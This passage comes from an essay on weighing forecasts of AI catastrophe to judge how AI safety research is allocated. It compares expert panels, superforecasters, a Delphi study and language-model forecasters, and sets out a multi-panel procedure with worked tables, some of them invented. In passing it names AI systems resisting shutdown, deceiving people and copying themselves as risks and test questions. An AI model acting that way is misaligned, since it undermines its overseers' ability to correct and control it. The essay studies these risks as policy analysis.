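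The funder can use the outcome to judge whom to trust because the camps here disagree about the answer, unlike the two people in the example from the 2023 debate, who thought a yes equally likely.

Scoring such questions avoids the circularity, since neither camp controls the outcome. But people from the two camps still choose the questions, and someone has to judge how closely the result bears on catastrophe. The Olympiad question separated the groups quite well, but it mostly tested their views on the speed of AI progress. A question about AI systems resisting shutdown would be closer to the disagreement about loss of control, if both camps agreed in advance on what would count as resistance.

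Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that observable losses of money or life might also be evidence about larger risks. How strong that evidence is depends on how quickly the probability of a disaster falls with its size. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chance of an event killing at least x people is proportional to x^(−α). If α = 1, an event that kills at least 800 million people is 16 million times less likely than one that kills at least 50, but if α = 0.5 it is only 4,000 times less likely. A few small events wouldn't be enough to estimate α precisely, and the largest disasters might have different causes from the small ones.

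The panels' forecasts would also need to differ for an event to show which panel is more accurate. On LEAP's question about a smaller AI-caused disaster by 2050, the median forecasts were 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters, so such a disaster would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models have no career stake in AI safety and can answer thousands of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a weekly updated dashboard of forecasts by four leading models. When it launched in September, the models were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model searches the web and submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four models' probabilities.

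The models' median forecast for an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity by the end of 2030 was 0.47%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, compared with 0.3% among LEAP's experts. Forecasts also varied by model. For 2050, the median was 6%, and forecasts ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The odds implied by those two forecasts differ by a factor of 5.3, not much less than the gap between the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters.

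Using the models would also change how a funder compared AI with other dangers. The models' median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 was 8.5%, and their estimate for AI was about 70% of that. For LEAP's experts, AI's share of the total was just under half.

There is good evidence that the models are skilled at short-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* describes how two AI systems then took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to humans and machines. Specialised forecasting systems usually perform best, but Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose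 models like those in AIRO are only about six months behind.

It is less clear how much of this skill is independent of human opinion. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from forecasting websites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and entrants can see the crowd's current probability before they answer. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of 527 entries, nearly all of them AI systems, scored worse than they would have by repeating that probability. None scored clearly better after Dominus corrected for running so many tests. On a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the crowd's probability and 68.1 with it, while repeating it would have scored 70.9.

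Dominus cautions that a forecast close to the crowd's isn't proof of copying, and the superforecasters saw the same numbers. The other half of the benchmark uses data series such as share prices, with no crowd forecast to copy, and AI systems do very well there. But extinction is more like the questions for which models had a crowd forecast. A model that searches for the risk of AI catastrophe will find safety researchers' essays and expert surveys, and was probably trained on many of them. AIRO therefore avoids selection by career, but the field's beliefs can still influence its forecasts through what the models read.

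The institute could measure part of this influence by running the same models with the field's websites blocked, or by showing them an invented expert survey whose median was sometimes 1% and sometimes 20%. If the forecasts rose and fell with the invented median, they would add little to the surveys. Removing the influence of training text would be harder. Astral Codex Ten's ideal test of long-range skill would have a model with no knowledge of modern events forecast decades that have already happened.

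AIRO also estimates how the risk would change if AI advanced faster than expected. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in six months would match its own 75th-percentile forecast, its forecast of catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. That figure deserves caution because, in the institute's tests about a year earlier, models did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Its experts also told Astral Codex Ten that asking a model to adopt the views of people who expect rapid progress makes it raise every AI-related estimate without really working out what would follow.

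### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

In a 2024 essay reissued in 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think none of these methods makes an estimate of existential risk fit for use in public policy. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. People have compared extinction from AI to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

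A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroid impacts, using physics and the record of past collisions, but nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. That leaves personal judgment, which needs a track record to be convincing, and the tournament's resolved questions didn't show whose judgment about extinction to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that putting a number on a guess makes it look like the output of a tested method.

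*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) makes the usual reply that every decision involves an implicit forecast. Suppose one grant would cut the risk of losing control of AI by 1% of its current level, and another of the same size would cut the risk of an engineered pandemic by 3%. If the two catastrophes would be equally bad, a funder who wants to prevent the most expected harm and chooses the first grant must think loss of control is at least three times as likely as an engineered pandemic. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar judgment in their own essay when they note that governments must set priorities and don't worry much about alien invasion. Nobody has a validated method for estimating the probability of an alien invasion either.

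The reply works better for research grants than for restrictions on what people may do. A grant decision implies only a rough ratio between two risks, which may hold across a wide range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would place a heavy burden on people who could reasonably reject the estimate behind it. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so their objection doesn't apply to a philanthropic funder. A government research agency falls in between, since it spends public money but doesn't limit anyone's freedom to build or use AI.

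Even an accurate probability may not tell a funder what to fund. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about whether people would get it from mainframes, laptops or game consoles. Similarly, a funder who knew the exact chance of an AI catastrophe still wouldn't know whether to pay for research on loss of control or on engineered pandemics.

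## Repeating the comparison with several panels

No panel has a record good enough to serve as the only benchmark. An analyst can instead repeat the comparison with several panels, ideally ones unlikely to share the same errors, and see which conclusions hold across them.

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Fix the question. "Is AI safety research well directed?" is too vague to answer. "How should a foundation divide its next $10 million among these risks to prevent the most deaths by 2050?" specifies the decision, the harm and the deadline.
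2. List the risks. Combine lists from several fields, and ask each panel an open question before showing it the list, so that people can add what is missing. Merge entries that overlap.
3. Match event definitions and dates. Every panel should estimate the same harm by the same year, on the same assumptions about AI progress.
4. Measure the allocation. Count papers, people and money separately where possible, and publish the rules for assigning them to risks.
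5. Compute each panel's ranking separately, with its benchmark shares and their uncertainty.
6. Adjust for tractability. Estimate how much the next grant would reduce each risk, given the work already under way.
7. Report which conclusions hold under every panel. For the others, say which panel disagrees and which estimate causes the disagreement.

### Why a single average misleads

In the invented example at the beginning, safety researchers put loss of control at 8% and an engineered pandemic at 2%, while an outside panel gave 1% and 3%. Averaging the two panels gives 4.5% and 2.5%, so loss of control gets a benchmark share of 64%. The 80% of the field's papers that cover loss of control then looks 16 percentage points too high. The gap is zero using only the safety researchers' estimates and 55 points using only the outside panel's. Someone who saw only the average would think the field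 was slightly off course, which neither panel's estimates support.

The result also depends on how the analyst averages. Averaging the log-odds instead gives loss of control a share of 54%. A simple average gives more weight to panels with larger numbers, so a panel can gain influence by exaggerating. Pooling individual answers gives the most weight to the largest survey, and the 1,321 machine-learning authors who answered the main extinction question would outnumber the 59 Summit respondents by 22 to 1.

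Giving more weight to panels whose members agree could be worse. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares those 1,321 researchers with language models that answered the same question. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, and the researchers' from 0% to 70%. The standard deviations were 4.6 and 23 percentage points. A common statistical method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which would make one model count as much as 25 researchers. But the models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement could easily reflect a shared error.

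A funder who needs a single answer can calculate how much weight each panel would need to justify the field's current allocation. Suppose the field devoted 60% of its papers to loss of control. If safety researchers get a weight of w and outsiders get the rest, the benchmark share is 25 + 55w percent, which equals 60% when w is about 0.64. A funder who gives safety researchers more weight than that should want more papers on loss of control, and one who gives them less should want fewer.

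### The 2026 Delphi study

A June 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues is useful for this procedure because it put many AI risks on one scale. In three rounds between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it could cause over the next five years. After each round, they saw the other experts' ratings and reasons and could revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

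The team recruited people by emailing a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a self-nomination form online, and approaching people through professional networks. It could track responses only for the emails and nominations, where 163 of the 826 people invited (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 people, 40% of the panel, apparently came through the form or the networks, where the response rate is unknown.

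Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's web page, mentions risk managers from financial firms, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. This group is much broader than AI safety researchers, but 99% of the panel had at least two years' experience working on AI risk, so they weren't outsiders to the field.

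Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried about AI than other experts, and that people may worry most about the risks they specialise in. Participants rated the severity only of risks on which they claimed expertise. The number claiming expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Each risk's estimate therefore comes from a different group, so the ranking could partly reflect which specialists worry most.

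One question avoided this problem by asking all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first (27%), followed by power centralization (24%). Dangerous capabilities tied for fourth. All three were also among the five most severe risks, so their high rankings don't depend only on specialists in those risks. Overreliance on AI, by contrast, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity.

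### Why its probabilities are so high

The experts' average estimates gave 18 of the 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments took no new measures against them. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same year. Much of the difference comes from how catastrophe is defined.

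| Estimate | Harm that counts | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, dangerous capabilities (mean) | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or harm to society on a similar scale | 2025–2030 | 21.5% |
| LEAP experts, AI-driven event (median) | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP experts, AI catastrophe (median) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% if AI progress is slow, 1% if rapid |

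The Delphi threshold is about 800 times lower than 10% of humanity, even counting only deaths. Financial losses, or harms such as a global collapse of democracy, can also meet the threshold without any deaths.

Figures from the Forecasting Research Institute help show whether the Delphi experts were also unusually pessimistic. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that the smaller AI-driven event would come by 2031, assuming it happens. Multiplying this by their estimates for 2050 (62% and 70%) gives about 16% for experts and 18% for superforecasters, close to the Delphi figures for the most severe risks. The comparison is rough, since LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths and can have any AI-related cause. But when $100 billion in damage is enough to qualify, the superforecasters' estimate no longer looks two thousand times lower than the Delphi panel's.

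The Delphi definition also leaves unclear whether losses over several years should be added together, whereas LEAP's question requires a single event. One Delphi participant argued that it would be extremely difficult to keep the harm from biased AI below $20 billion a year. Over five years that comes to $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic if losses are added together, even if no single event cost more than a few million.

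The figures are also high because they are means, and a few very high answers can raise a mean well above the median, as happened among the machine-learning authors.

The Delphi percentages therefore can't go into the same benchmark as the tournament's. They are more useful for comparing the 24 risks with one another, because all 24 have the same scale and deadline. Even then, two equally probable risks may not be equally harmful. Saeri and colleagues point out that permanent authoritarian rule might be as bad as 100 million deaths, although their scale puts it in the same category as one million deaths.

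### A worked comparison

The study's five most severe risks, in its own terms, are:

- dangerous capabilities, meaning AI systems that can do things like deceive people, design weapons or copy themselves;
- weapons and cyberattacks, in which people use AI to cause mass harm;
- power centralization, in which AI concentrates power and wealth in a few groups;
- competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race to develop AI and release unsafe systems;
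- false information that AI systems generate or spread unintentionally.

Their probabilities of catastrophic harm add up to 89.9%, and dividing each by this total gives its benchmark share. The allocation in the table is a made-up example.

| Risk | Catastrophic probability | Benchmark share | Illustrative allocation | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 23.9% | 40% | +0.51 |
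| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 23.4% | 25% | +0.07 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 20.0% | 5% | −1.39 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 18.5% | 10% | −0.61 |
| False information | 12.8% | 14.2% | 20% | +0.34 |

The log ratio is the natural logarithm of the allocation divided by the benchmark share. It is zero when the two match, +0.69 when a risk gets twice its benchmark share and −0.69 when it gets half. (A risk with no papers at all would have a ratio of minus infinity, so an analyst should report it separately.)

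A large ratio is harder to attribute to bias than a small one. For 5% to be the right share for power centralization, the panel must have overstated the odds of that risk 5.6-fold while getting the other four right. That error would be nearly as large as the gap between the machine-learning authors and the Summit respondents. The apparent surplus of work on false information would disappear if the panel had understated that risk's odds by a factor of only 1.6, which is about the difference between technical and policy people within the safety field.

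The estimates also have sampling error, and the 95% interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5%. If the other estimates stay fixed, the log ratio for this category could be anywhere from +0.33 to −0.13, so we can't tell from this example whether it gets too much work or too little. The other four ratios keep the same signs under the same test.

Some entries also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If those two categories covered exactly the same catastrophes, their combined benchmark share would be 31% instead of 47%. The 65% of the work that goes to them would then look much more excessive, with a log ratio of +0.73 instead of +0.32.

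To complete the procedure, the analyst needs estimates of the same five risks from other panels. None appear to exist, so the next table uses an invented outside panel.

| Risk | Outside panel's estimate | Benchmark share | Log ratio | Log ratio from Delphi panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 16% | +0.92 | +0.51 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 8% | 32% | −0.25 | +0.07 |
| Power centralization | 5% | 20% | −1.39 | −1.39 |
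| Competitive dynamics | 3% | 12% | −0.18 | −0.61 |
| False information | 5% | 20% | 0 | +0.34 |

The outsiders rate every risk much lower than the Delphi panel does, but both panels' estimates imply that dangerous capabilities get more than their benchmark share of research and that power centralization gets far less. An analyst could report both conclusions with some confidence. Competitive dynamics also get less than their benchmark share under both panels' estimates, though only slightly less under the outsiders'. The panels disagree about weapons and cyberattacks, and false information appears to get more than its benchmark share only under the Delphi panel's estimates.

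### Rankings that reverse

In real surveys, the order of two risks can change with the question as well as the panel, as it does for misalignment and false information.

| Panel and measure | Misalignment | False information | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi experts, probability of catastrophic harm | About 17% | 12.8% | Misalignment |
| Delphi experts, mean severity out of 5 | Below 3.44 | 3.44 | False information |
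| Machine-learning researchers, greatest worry | 4.0% | 8.8% | False information |

The Delphi results are consistent with each other because mean severity depends on all five levels of harm. These invented distributions show how the reversal can happen:

| | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 17% | 29% | 27% | 17% | 3.24 |
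| False information | 2% | 12% | 38% | 35% | 13% | 3.45 |

Misalignment is more likely to be catastrophic but also more likely to do almost no harm. Mean severity counts each step on the scale equally, although "substantial" harm means at most 99 deaths and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million. A funder who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible should therefore give more weight to the probability of catastrophe than to mean severity.

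The machine-learning researchers whom O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed weren't estimating probabilities, so their answers could differ from the Delphi panel's because of the questions, the respondents or both. Asking machine-learning researchers the Delphi questions would help separate these explanations.

O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers to choose from a list of negative impacts that an earlier survey had shown to the British public. The researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. This agreement is a good reason to include disinformation in any list of AI risks, but it isn't evidence that disinformation could cause a catastrophe.

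The panels also rank misuse and loss of control differently. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control as the main cause of existential risk, and almost none gave malicious use. The machine-learning researchers most often chose malicious use as their greatest worry. Both could be right if misuse causes more harm overall but loss of control is more likely to end in extinction.

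Even the same experts can rank risks differently when they assume a different future. The Delphi experts also estimated each risk on the assumption that organisations and governments took "pragmatic", cost-effective measures against it. They then gave environmental harm a 12% chance of being catastrophic, the same as for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks, although it wasn't among the five most severe risks without those measures. Their estimate for competitive dynamics fell from 16.6% to 7%, below the 9% for misalignment. A funder who expects governments to act soon should use these estimates, or at least check whether they would change the decision.

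### From the size of a risk to a priority

The largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, partly because additional work usually achieves less as more people join it.

Suppose each doubling of effort removes the same fraction of every risk, and all five catastrophes are equally bad. The value of the next researcher is then roughly proportional to the risk's probability divided by the number of people already working on it. If 100 researchers followed the illustrative allocation, this ratio would be 18/5 = 3.6 for power centralization and 21/25 = 0.84 for weapons and cyberattacks, so the next researcher would do about 4.3 times as much good on power centralization. Weapons and cyberattacks would be the better choice only if doubling the effort on power centralization removed less than a quarter as large a fraction of its risk as doubling the effort on weapons and cyberattacks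 would remove of theirs.

The calculation should include people outside the field. If governments already employed 75 other researchers to prevent AI-enabled attacks, the value for weapons and cyberattacks would fall to 0.21.

Who can act also matters. The Delphi experts assigned the most responsibility to governance bodies and general-purpose AI developers, and much less to users and the wider public, whom they considered the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards can't solve problems caused by market structure, such as the concentration of power. If that problem is neglected, the best response may be to fund competition lawyers or economists instead of more machine-learning research.

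Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts how tractable each risk was. With pragmatic measures, the estimated probability of catastrophe fell by almost 60% for competitive dynamics but by only about 40% for power centralization, which hints that competitive dynamics may be more tractable. But they caution that a large fall could also mean that measures are already under way, or that a risk had further to fall. The experts were also imagining efforts across society, which could be far larger than anything a research grant could fund.

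O'Brien and colleagues did ask about tractability in their survey of 53 experts on 105 research areas. On a scale from 1 to 5, respondents rated importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or costing more than $10 billion. They rated tractability, also from 1 to 5, by how far they agreed that spending $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

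| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Controlling access to AI systems | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

Respondents rated controlling access as slightly more important than monitoring agents, but it scores much lower because they doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger and longer programmes for such work. Tractability therefore depends partly on the funder's budget, so a small foundation and a government could reasonably reach different rankings from the same survey.

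The scores are also fragile. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered "agree" instead of "strongly agree", that area would have dropped to third. Multiplying answers on a five-point scale probably also understates the differences between areas. The top area scores only 1.6 times as high as access control, but the next dollar could easily do ten times as much good in one area as in another.

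This is also the field's ranking of its own work. The list deliberately leaves out policy and governance, so it excludes much of the work on power centralization and competitive dynamics. A funder could still use it to choose among technical projects after other panels have helped divide the money among risks.

### Where AI research goes

The measured allocation can be as uncertain as the benchmark. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading AI companies and six US universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research with the help of a language model. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias came mostly from universities.

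They also searched all the papers for terms related to high-risk uses, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers matched. For misinformation, they counted eight company papers and 53 university papers, after dividing credit for joint work.

This search matched particular words in titles and abstracts. The misinformation category, for example, included only papers that used "misinformation", "disinformation", "spam" or "phishing". It would therefore include a paper on filtering spam but could easily miss one on training models to tell the truth. Only 38% of the misinformation papers counted as safety research.

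The results also depend on what the analyst counts. Companies produced 15% of the medical papers but received 58% of the citations to them. Citations may measure influence better than paper counts do, but a single omission can distort the total. Strauss and colleagues found that their data left out an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, while the recorded total for all of OpenAI's work was 17,709.

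Published papers are a particularly poor measure of what companies do. Strauss's team cites a report that Google DeepMind may be publishing less for competitive reasons. A company could also employ many people to stop its products spreading false information without publishing anything about it. An analyst would need staff numbers or budgets to tell whether a company is neglecting a problem or working on it without publishing.

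Silva's study of conference papers found very little research on catastrophic risks, while Strauss and colleagues found very little on the harms of products in use, which they partly blame on the influence of ideas about existential risk. These findings can both be right, because most of the papers are about methods such as alignment and testing, which could help with either kind of harm.

The two studies also use different benchmarks. Strauss and colleagues judge which harms matter partly by looking at lawsuits, such as those over copyright and chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Lawsuits are less likely than surveys to be skewed by the selection of worried experts, but they can't cover catastrophes that haven't happened.

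Counting mentions can also make shallow attention look like serious work. Hung and colleagues found that, for nearly every risk, fewer than half of the US federal documents that mentioned it covered it in detail. They therefore scored each sector as √(s(0.1 + 0.9d)), where s is the share of documents that mention the sector and d is the share of those that discuss it in detail. A sector mentioned in half of the documents, and discussed in detail in a tenth of those, scores 0.31, while one mentioned in 30% of documents, and discussed in detail in 40% of those, scores 0.37. A count of papers could be adjusted in the same way, so that a sentence about bioweapons in an introduction doesn't count as research on bioweapons.

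Hung and colleagues calculate each sector's overall score by squaring the gaps between vulnerability and coverage before averaging them. Squaring removes the minus signs, so a sector with too much attention on one risk and too little on another can score the same as a sector with too little on both. An analyst should avoid copying this method. Log ratios distinguish the two sectors if the analyst reports them separately for each risk.

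### How the procedure fails

Two panels can appear to disagree because their questions used different definitions. One warning sign is a gap too large for differences between the respondents to plausibly explain, such as the factor of 60 between the Delphi panel's 21.5% and the highest tournament estimate for 2030. The analyst should look for a third survey that uses one panel's definition with the other panel's kind of respondent, as LEAP's $100 billion question nearly does. If there isn't one, the two sets of estimates should stay in separate benchmarks.

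The influence of a risk list drawn up by the field is harder to detect, because it can make the panels appear to agree. If the list leaves out a risk, every panel will give that risk a benchmark share of zero. The best sign of an omission is a large number of open answers that don't fit the list. Among the machine-learning researchers, 5.4% were most worried about people misunderstanding AI and 5.1% about hype. Both worries were more common than those about alignment and control, but neither has an obvious place among the 24 Delphi risks. The Delphi list comes from 74 earlier frameworks, so it is probably much broader than a list by safety researchers alone.

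Respondents' comments can also show that the questions don't suit a listed risk. The Delphi study included the welfare of AI systems, but its severity scale had no category for harm to them. Several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as a judgment that the subject is unimportant.

The procedure also fails if the analyst chooses a panel after learning its answer. An analyst who wants to play down extinction can cite the 3% of machine-learning researchers who named it as their greatest worry, while one who wants to emphasise it can cite the 16.2% mean probability from another survey of the same profession. The sign of this is that the analyst's reason for including one survey applies equally well to another that they left out.

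For new surveys, the analyst can publish the choice of panels before collecting any answers. For surveys already published, the best alternative is to set a rule for which ones qualify, include every survey that meets it, and repeat the comparison with each one left out in turn. The rule also needs a justification, because a minimum of 50 respondents would keep both the Summit survey, with 59, and the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, with 53, while a minimum of 60 would remove both.
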